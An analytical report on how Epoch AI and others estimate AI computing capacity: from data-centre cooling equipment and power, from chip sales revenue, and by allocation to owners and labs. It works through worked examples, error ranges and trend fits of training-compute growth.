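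The cooling method doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model and relies on other evidence for them. It expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### From IT power to chips

The next step is a division:

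number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and IT overhead).

Power per chip is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. The overhead covers everything else that draws IT power, including ordinary processors, memory, networking and storage. Epoch AI calculates part of this overhead separately for Nvidia's servers. For other makers, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, derived from a recent Nvidia server design.

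Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,200 watts each, roughly the figure for Nvidia's B200. With an overhead of 1.74,

100,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips.

A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the site has a capacity of about 120,000 H100e.

The answer depends heavily on the chip. The table shows the same calculation for an H100, which draws 700 watts, with the overhead kept at 1.74. The figures for the Google and Huawei chips are Epoch's estimates for actual sites, scaled to 100 MW. The Google site is Lake Mariner, with figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database. The Huawei site is in Inner Mongolia and is discussed below.

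| Chip assumed | Chips in 100 MW | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 63,000 | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 48,000 | 120,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

At the same power, the highest capacity is almost three times the lowest. The number of chips is also a poor guide to capacity, because the Huawei site has more chips than the B200 site but less than half the computing capacity.

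Even when the owner is known, an estimate based on power can be far off, because chips improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists every building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, at 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, adds 40,000 H100e, and the third, which probably opened in June 2026, adds 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fifth building to add 401,000 in 2028, ten times as much as the first, although construction hadn't begun in May 2026. An analyst who got the power exactly right but assumed chips one generation too old could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

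Epoch AI sometimes learns the chip type from the companies. Otherwise it infers the type from the site's owner and opening date, using its estimates of which chips each company was buying and allowing about three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s. This inference could be circular, because some of the estimates of chip ownership come from studying data centres, but Epoch AI says it uses only the parts that don't.

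Different assumptions about a site's chips can change a compute estimate even when the power estimate stays nearly the same. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its figure for the site's power only fell from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had previously assumed about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips. The revised estimate has fewer than 23,000 of them, along with older and newer Huawei chips and 84,000 of the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

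### How accurate the power estimates are

Omaha also provides the clearest check on the cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions.

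This agreement is impressive, but it tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity, and a correct cooling figure doesn't guarantee a correct figure for IT power. Epoch estimates that each Omaha building has 79 MW of IT power, far less than 210 MW of cooling would seem to imply. Spare cooling units may explain some of the difference.

Epoch AI has found a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's predictions were nearly exact in both. At other sites, it compared the predictions with other references, such as a power estimate calculated from a known number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of those values. Epoch had used the same reference data to adjust the model after larger initial errors, so the errors at new sites may well be larger. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the predicted value, depending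 on how the operator runs it.

After further analysis, Epoch AI expected 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW example, the range is about 71 to 140 MW, or 86,000 to 168,000 H100e if the chips are B200s. This range doesn't account for mistakes in identifying the chips.

Abilene is one of the best-documented sites, yet Epoch AI's six estimates of its total facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building, with the highest 37% above the lowest. Some come from direct reports of capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent estimate, and about 103 MW of that is IT power. This choice is close to the bottom of the range. If 190 MW were correct, the eight buildings would have about 340 MW more facility power in total than Epoch assumes.

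The worst published mistake was about Microsoft's Wisconsin site, where Epoch's researchers mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative cooling towers. They estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled. Evaporating water removes much more heat than blowing air over a sealed loop, so evaporative towers would have supported far more computing. The confusion is understandable, because the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the part of the site then running had 369 megawatts of IT power, and it no longer lists the cooling model among the evidence for that figure.

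Someone with a sense of what is plausible caught this misidentification because it inflated the estimate for the site several times over. A 50% overestimate might have gone unnoticed.

Substations can provide another check. The Memphis utility had published a map showing a planned 150 MW substation at Colossus. Satellite images later showed a second substation of about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility confirmed that figure. The site's cooling equipment is less informative. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch used it to estimate a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

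Uncertainty about when each building opened adds further error. Between 28 October and 1 November 2026, Epoch's figure for the computing running at Abilene doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100e. Half of the increase was a revision of its earlier estimate, and the other half was new capacity that Epoch judged had come into use. Estimates of what a company could have used in a particular month are therefore less certain than the power estimates alone would suggest.

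### What images cannot show

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts could hardly tell from them the type of chips, their number or the power they used. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can support broad estimates of capacity and check companies' claims about construction. Epoch's results since then mostly support the Federation's view on power, but Heim and Pilz's objection still seems right for chips. The best clues from outside are indirect. At Abilene, for example, some later buildings had the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. Epoch took this as a sign that they held the same number of servers, each drawing a little more power, which fitted Nvidia's newer B300.

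Images also don't show who rents the chips. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database and a user for 71, and marks some of these names as speculative. In October 2026 it changed the listed owner of the chips at one large Chinese site from VNET, a data centre company, to ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, and labelled the new entry speculative. The owner and the user can be competitors. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, which SpaceXAI owns.

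An outsider also can't tell from a data centre's roof whether the chips inside are training models or answering users. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to people familiar with the plan, DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Someone who saw only the finished building might reasonably take it for a huge training cluster.

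Capacity estimates also give little information about how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average power consumption is 60–80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

The link between a site and a cluster is perhaps the hardest to establish. A campus may hold several separate clusters, and a cluster may extend beyond one campus. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes technology that can link its AI data centres in a distributed network. If Microsoft trains a model across several sites, the largest site is smaller than the largest cluster. Photographs don't show underground fibre-optic cables, and even a view of the cables wouldn't show which jobs ran over them.

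### Horinger, a site with few documents

American permits make sites such as Abilene unusually easy to study. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Much less information was available for that site, so the paper relies mainly on satellite images and the cooling model.

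The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to house powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

Cottier and Bye then had to decide which buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", because satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments and a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. A local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet running, and they expected it to open in December 2026.

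A building with full cooling may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. This lowers the four buildings' IT power from 286 to 216 MW, including 170 MW for the three running buildings.

Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

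The occupancy figure needs more scrutiny than it would at an American site with good records, because it is an average for a whole district and Huawei might fill its flagship campus faster than its neighbours fill theirs. If every rack in the three buildings were in use, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100e, almost a third more than the published estimate.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all 910C chips. That share is plausible, but 7% or 18% would have been too, so the check can rule out only very large errors. It also relies on the same sales estimates they had used to choose the chips.

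The study's main conclusion holds despite this much uncertainty. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, has about 14 times Horinger's central estimate, and the ratio would be about eight at the top of the interval. The claim that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity is a little less certain, because 141,000 H100e would be nearly 13%. Comparisons between Chinese sites are even less certain. Cottier and Bye name Wuhu as one of only two sites they found that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. After Epoch's November revision, that is true of Wuhu's and Horinger's projected capacities (151,000 and 141,000 H100e) but not of their current ones.

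### Counting from announcements instead

An earlier dataset worked in the opposite direction, from chips to power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Pilz and Heim, the two sceptics about satellite images, were among its authors. The dataset's main sources were company announcements, entries in Epoch's database of models, and the Top500, a supercomputer ranking that owners enter voluntarily. The team added automated Google searches, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and opening date by hand.

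To qualify, a system had to be on one continuous campus, use chips suited to training AI models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. The last condition kept the list manageable, but it means a cluster large enough to qualify in 2019 might have been far too small in 2025.

A company's chip count, when accurate, is much more precise than an estimate from counting fans. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus in March 2025 with 200,000 Nvidia chips and a power requirement of about 300 MW. At the same power per chip, the 200 to 500 MW range from the cooling equipment would correspond to between 133,000 and 333,000 chips.

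Public data are incomplete because companies choose what to announce. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Google's own chips, for example, are underrepresented because the company says little about where it installs them. Coverage is better for the systems that matter most to forecasters. The dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. But a company may prefer not to discuss its largest cluster.

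Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presents the satellite-based database as a way to verify capacity independently of such announcements. The database began with 13 American sites and, by Epoch's estimate, now covers nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. With some exceptions, it includes only data centres that opened in 2024 or later or are still under construction, so for the clusters that trained earlier models, researchers still depend largely on what the owners chose to publish.

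## Estimating the total number of chips from sales

A database of sites leaves out undiscovered sites. Sales are easier to count completely, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them publish accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of deliveries since 2022, combines those accounts with company statements and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million in that year.

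### From revenue to chips

For a company that sells to outside customers, the calculation for each type of chip is

number of chips = revenue × share of revenue from that chip / average price.

Multiplying the result by the chip's speed relative to an H100 converts it to H100e.

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the total and is the best documented seller. It reports its revenue from data centre computing every quarter, separately from networking equipment. It doesn't regularly break that revenue down by chip, so Epoch estimates each chip's share from remarks in earnings reports and calls. Nvidia has no public price list, so Epoch takes prices from the press and analysts, who often don't make clear whether a price is for a bare chip or a share of a complete server. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the chips alone.

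The quarter that ended in April 2025 shows how much these assumptions matter. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, its slower chip for China, which was about 13% of computing revenue, so computing revenue was about $35 billion. Nvidia said Blackwell, its newest generation, made up nearly 70% of it. The table treats all Blackwell revenue as B200 sales and assigns the remainder to the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Each price is the geometric mean of Epoch's range.

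| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Price used | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $24.5 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 660,000 | 1,650,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $35 billion | | | 1,290,000 | 1,940,000 |

The total would be 2.2 million H100e if every price were at the bottom of its range, and 1.7 million if every price were at the top. A modest mistake about the product mix changes the total less. If Blackwell made up 60% of revenue instead of 70%, and the H100 and H200 made up the difference, the total would fall by 5%.

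Missing a change of generation would be much worse. An analyst who divided the whole $35 billion by the price of an H100 would get 1.37 million chips, close to the table's count. But they would also put the capacity at 1.37 million H100e, about 30% too low, because a dollar spent on Blackwell bought far more computing. The H20 has the opposite effect, since it makes up nearly a third of the chips in the table but 3% of the capacity.

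Outsiders have had one good opportunity to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper result is weaker evidence because Epoch had already used Nvidia's figure to adjust the model. Epoch says that in January 2026 it fixed a bug that had made the count too low. The corrected count was higher than Nvidia's, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly to bring it down. The Blackwell result, about 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

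### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and until 2026 it kept them for its own data centres, so it had no chip revenue from which to estimate their number. The estimate can instead use revenue from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom processors, the category that includes TPUs, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google.

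The price also has to be worked out, this time from what a TPU costs to make:

price = manufacturing cost / (1 − Broadcom's profit margin).

A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, so Google pays $12,500 if the supplier's margin is 60%. Epoch's range of margins, 50% to 65%, gives prices from $10,000 to $14,300. Epoch's median price is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more chips.

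There is also little public information about which TPUs Broadcom was making in any given quarter. In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly production moved to newer models. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their capacity by 36%.

In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. A month earlier, Epoch had estimated 2.5 million. Epoch started from two large Amazon sites, which it believed held about a million of the chips, and scaled up using a guess about how much of Amazon's fleet was there. Its estimate implied that the two sites held about 40% of all Trainium2 chips, but by Amazon's count the share was closer to three-quarters.

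For Huawei, Epoch relies on other people's estimates, which vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C for 2025. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascends in total, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for the year, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval seems too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers, converted at Epoch's rates, come to about 390,000 H100e. Cambricon, a much smaller, Shanghai-listed Chinese designer, is easier to count because its annual report gives the number of units sold.

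Most of Epoch's intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The intervals don't account for chips that Epoch leaves out, such as those from Intel, Cerebras, and Meta's and Microsoft's in-house programmes. Epoch thinks these chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### From sales to owners

Chip sellers rarely name their customers. Nvidia reports how much of its revenue comes from certain groups of customers, but the groups change. For several quarters, it said that about half of its data centre revenue came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it said that slightly over half came from its top five customers, including Meta. Since the percentage barely changed when Meta was added, the five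 companies' combined share had fallen.

Epoch divides this revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%. It then compares the results with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch therefore raised the share to about 13%.

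A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest customers pay less. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is about 1.06.

A few owners publish enough data to make these steps unnecessary. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 of them at the end of 2024 and has since disclosed its power capacity every quarter. Epoch's interval for CoreWeave is therefore very narrow, at 811,000 to 866,000 H100e for the end of 2025.

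Google was the largest owner at that date, with 4.98 million H100e. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.31 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The five companies' combined share had grown from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI.

Intervals for different owners can overlap even when it is fairly certain which owner has more chips. Epoch AI points out that part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. An error in that total would move the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers in the same direction.

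### From owners to users

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI laboratory, mostly use chips that their parent companies own. To estimate DeepMind's computing, Epoch AI multiplies Google's fleet by the share of chips already running and then by DeepMind's share of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e.

The share of Google's AI computing used by DeepMind's models is largely a guess. Google has said that its cloud business used about half of its AI computing in 2025. Google's cloud customers also use DeepMind's models, so Epoch assumes that these models took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. The average is 46%, but Epoch considers anything from 32% to 67% plausible. It calls its equivalent figure for Meta, about half, "pretty rough".

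The table shows how much uncertainty this step adds. All figures are for the end of 2025.

| | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Owned by Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
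| Used by Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Used by SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

For Google's fleet, the top of the interval is 1.4 times the bottom. For DeepMind it is 2.5 times.

Epoch estimates OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing from how many chips their electrical capacity could run, not from the number of chips owned by the companies they rent from. For OpenAI, it assumes the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, with a short delay for installation. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bills gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, at 506,000 and 384,000.

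It isn't always clear which chips to include in a company's computing total. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter.

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. The five therefore used about 38% of the world's running capacity with a three-month delay and 51% with a six-month delay. The 51% figure is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean fewer chips running at Google and Meta.

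### Comparing sales with located sites

The chips that Nvidia and the others have sold should be in data centres, apart from those in transit or storage. Comparing total sales with the total at known sites therefore gives an idea of how much the site database misses. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

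The database's 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. If the chips missing from the database are about as power-efficient as those in it, the world total is about 34 gigawatts, with an interval of 20 to 52 gigawatts.

Epoch AI made an earlier version of this comparison in March 2026, when it had located 5.2 million H100e in operation. That was 26% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, a cutoff that allowed three months for installation. If installation took six months, the 5.2 million should be compared with the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025, which raises coverage to about 33%. Chips waiting for installation could therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it. CoreWeave's experience suggests that the wait is getting shorter, since its delay between receiving chips and earning money from them fell from about three months in early 2025 to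 weeks by the end of the year.

Small sites could account for much more. The missing 54% corresponds to about 18 gigawatts, which would fill more than 180 sites of just under 100 MW each. CoreWeave shows how a large fleet can go mostly unlocated. Epoch estimates that it had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. In the mid-2026 site data, sites listing CoreWeave as owner held only about 40,000 H100e at that date, or 83,000 if a site first recorded in March 2026 is included. Some of the rest may be at sites whose owner Epoch hasn't identified, and some may be in buildings that opened before 2024, which the database mostly excludes.

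The database also has few sites in some countries. Only three of the 86 sites then listed were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch's data. But China can't explain most of the gap. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100e of officially sold Nvidia chips and 700,000 H100e from Huawei, together about 6% of the world total. Other countries may account for as much of the gap. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for national computing projects, and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main markets.

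Some chips are not in the country listed in the sales records. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The upper figure is four times Nvidia's official total for China. These chips are already counted in worldwide sales, so their diversion makes them harder to locate but doesn't change the total. Even at the top of the range, they would be about 8% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

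An error in one of the two counts may explain the rest of the gap. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its ownership data had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips from the sales total, though this probably makes little difference because so much of the capacity is recent. The site figures also change quickly. Epoch's latest update raised both of its figures for Colossus 2 by about a third, to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, so the site now ranks ahead of New Carlisle by power too.

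Missing sites are probably the largest part of the gap. Coverage rose from 26% in March to 44% in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites, even though the world's stock of chips was growing rapidly. Some of the increase came from new buildings, but Epoch was also adding sites that were already running. Public data can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from undiscovered sites and how much from counting errors. Separating the two would require records of where each seller's chips went, which a regulator could also use to check developers' reports.

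## From separate estimates to a trend

Forecasters use estimates of individual models and sites mainly to work out how fast training compute and clusters are growing. A growth rate can be more reliable than the estimates behind it, because some of their errors cancel out. But the growth rate also depends on which models the analyst includes and which have estimates at all.

### Fitting a line

Training compute has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, so analysts take the logarithm of each estimate and fit

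log₁₀ C = a + b × t,

where C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years. They choose the a and b that put the line as close as possible to all the points. The slope b then gives the growth rate:

growth per year = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / b

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This is a slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate uses models that were among the five largest of their time.

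Two models are enough for a rough check of the growth rate. OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10^26. That is a 1,700-fold increase in 5.1 years, or 4.3x a year. If the Grok 4 estimate were off by a factor of three in either direction, the growth rate could be anywhere from 3.4x to 5.3x a year. A trend line fitted to dozens of models depends much less on any single estimate.

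The published intervals usually come from a method called the bootstrap. The analyst draws models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then fits the line again. After about a thousand rounds, the analyst takes the middle 90% of the slopes as the interval. This interval shows how much the rate depends on which models are in the dataset, but it doesn't account for errors that most of the estimates share.

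### Which models to include

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted trend lines to several subsets of the same database, using models released up to May of that year. A "notable" model advanced the state of the art, drew over 1,000 citations, had many users or mattered historically. A "frontier" model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

| Models included | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
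|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models since 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models since 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models since 2018, fitted with the AlphaGo systems | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x | 3.7 months |
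| Ten largest language models since mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's five main GPT models | 10.9x | 4.0–62.6x | 3.5 months |

These differences compound quickly. Over five years, 4.2x a year is a 1,300-fold increase and 5.3x a year is a 4,200-fold increase.

Most of the differences have an explanation. Language models started small and grew very fast until about 2020, when the largest of them caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. The AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, used most of their compute to simulate games. They were so large for 2017 that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The number of models in the "top" group hardly affects the estimate. Any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gives growth of between 5.2x and 5.4x a year since 2010.

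Choosing the best models instead of the largest makes a much bigger difference. In September 2025, Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, which works out to growth of less than about 1.6x a year. The training compute of the largest models grew about 5x a year over the same period, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors. Forecasts of the best available model therefore shouldn't assume that its compute will grow 5x a year.

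Selection also explains why early studies disagreed so much. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11x a year. Alex Lyzhov concluded in 2021 that growth had since almost stopped, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released three years earlier. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems and argued that both studies had fitted one line to two groups. They found that compute for ordinary models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while compute for a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in 2015, had doubled about every ten months. They had picked the very large models by intuition and then found a statistical rule that matched their choices,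 and they said they weren't confident in the distinction.

The growth rate for all notable models has been steadier. Epoch's researchers estimated it at 4.4x a year in 2022 and 4.1x in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4x again in September 2025.

A steady rate for past models doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Suppose a forecaster had fitted these lines in June 2020, just after GPT-3 came out. By Epoch's calculation, training compute had until then grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, puts the largest model between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25, is within that range, but the range spans a factor of 15. Epoch also showed that growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 leads almost exactly to Gemini Ultra, but this is a weaker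 test because Epoch had chosen the 4x rate using data that included Gemini Ultra.

### Growth of the largest clusters

Pilz and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to 57 clusters that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and were among the world's ten most powerful at the time. The 16-bit speed of these leading clusters grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. Growth was 2.7x a year for company clusters and 1.9x for government and university clusters.

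According to a more recent figure from Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Most of the apparent acceleration between the two studies probably comes from the change in what was measured. Epoch measures 8-bit speed and counts only the largest site, which nowadays always belongs to a company. When Pilz and colleagues measured company clusters by 8-bit speed, they found growth of 3.2x a year, starting from 2021.

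The 3.3x figure is based on only ten data points, one for each time a site set a new record. To test how much errors in those points matter, Epoch refitted the line 1,000 times, each time randomly varying every site's capacity and opening date within their likely errors and picking out the record-holders again. In 90% of these runs, the growth rate was between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Epoch calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. It also thinks its data are probably missing at least one record-holder.

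The record for the largest site also rises in jumps. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expects several far larger ones within a few months, including Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100e. A trend line fitted in the summer of 2027 would therefore probably show a slowdown that might disappear if the line were refitted six months later.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

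Random errors in individual estimates have little effect on a long trend, because overestimates and underestimates occur throughout the period and largely cancel out. Suppose a dataset has 60 models spread evenly over six years, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, which is Epoch's standard for its Confident label. If the errors are independent, the fitted growth rate has a 90% chance of being within about 8% of the true rate.

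Growth rates estimated over short periods are much less reliable. With ten such models over two years, true growth of 4.5x a year could easily be estimated at anywhere from about 2.5x to 8x. In 2024, Epoch fitted a line to notable models released since its previous study 27 months earlier and got 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

A constant bias moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every estimate is half the true value, the growth rate is still right, but forecasts of when models will reach a given size, such as a legal threshold, are too late. At growth of 4.5x a year, the delay is five or six months.

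Errors that change over time are the most damaging. Suppose estimates are accurate at the start of a three-year period but too low by a factor of three by the end. If true compute grows 4.5x a year, it increases 91-fold over the period, but the estimates increase only 30-fold, which looks like 3.1x a year. Adding more models whose estimates have the same error would narrow the uncertainty interval around 3.1x without moving it closer to 4.5x.

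Several such biases are plausible. Counting only pre-training could understate total compute by a growing margin. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and a count that left it out would go from almost exactly right to half the true total. Estimates from benchmark scores can be too high for newer models, which need less compute to get the same score. Assuming that each generation must be bigger than the last has a similar effect, and Anthropic's recent statement about its Claude models suggests that some guesses made this way were too high. It isn't clear which of these biases is currently largest, so the published growth rate of 5x a year could be too high or too low.

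### The models without estimates

Missing data can bias a trend in the same way. Epoch AI found a mild case when it split the growth of training compute since 2018 into its causes. The number of chips per run had grown 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the length of runs 1.53x. These multiply to 3.6x a year, but training compute had grown 4.2x. The results differed mainly because each figure came from a slightly different set of models, depending on what developers had disclosed. When Epoch used only models with all three figures, the product rose to 4.3x.

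The gaps in the data on recent models are much larger. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from the relationship between compute and ability, but found the public data inadequate. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. The compute figures come mostly from Epoch AI. For ability, the audit uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

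| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

All 35 open-weight systems in the sample had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including all those released in 2026.

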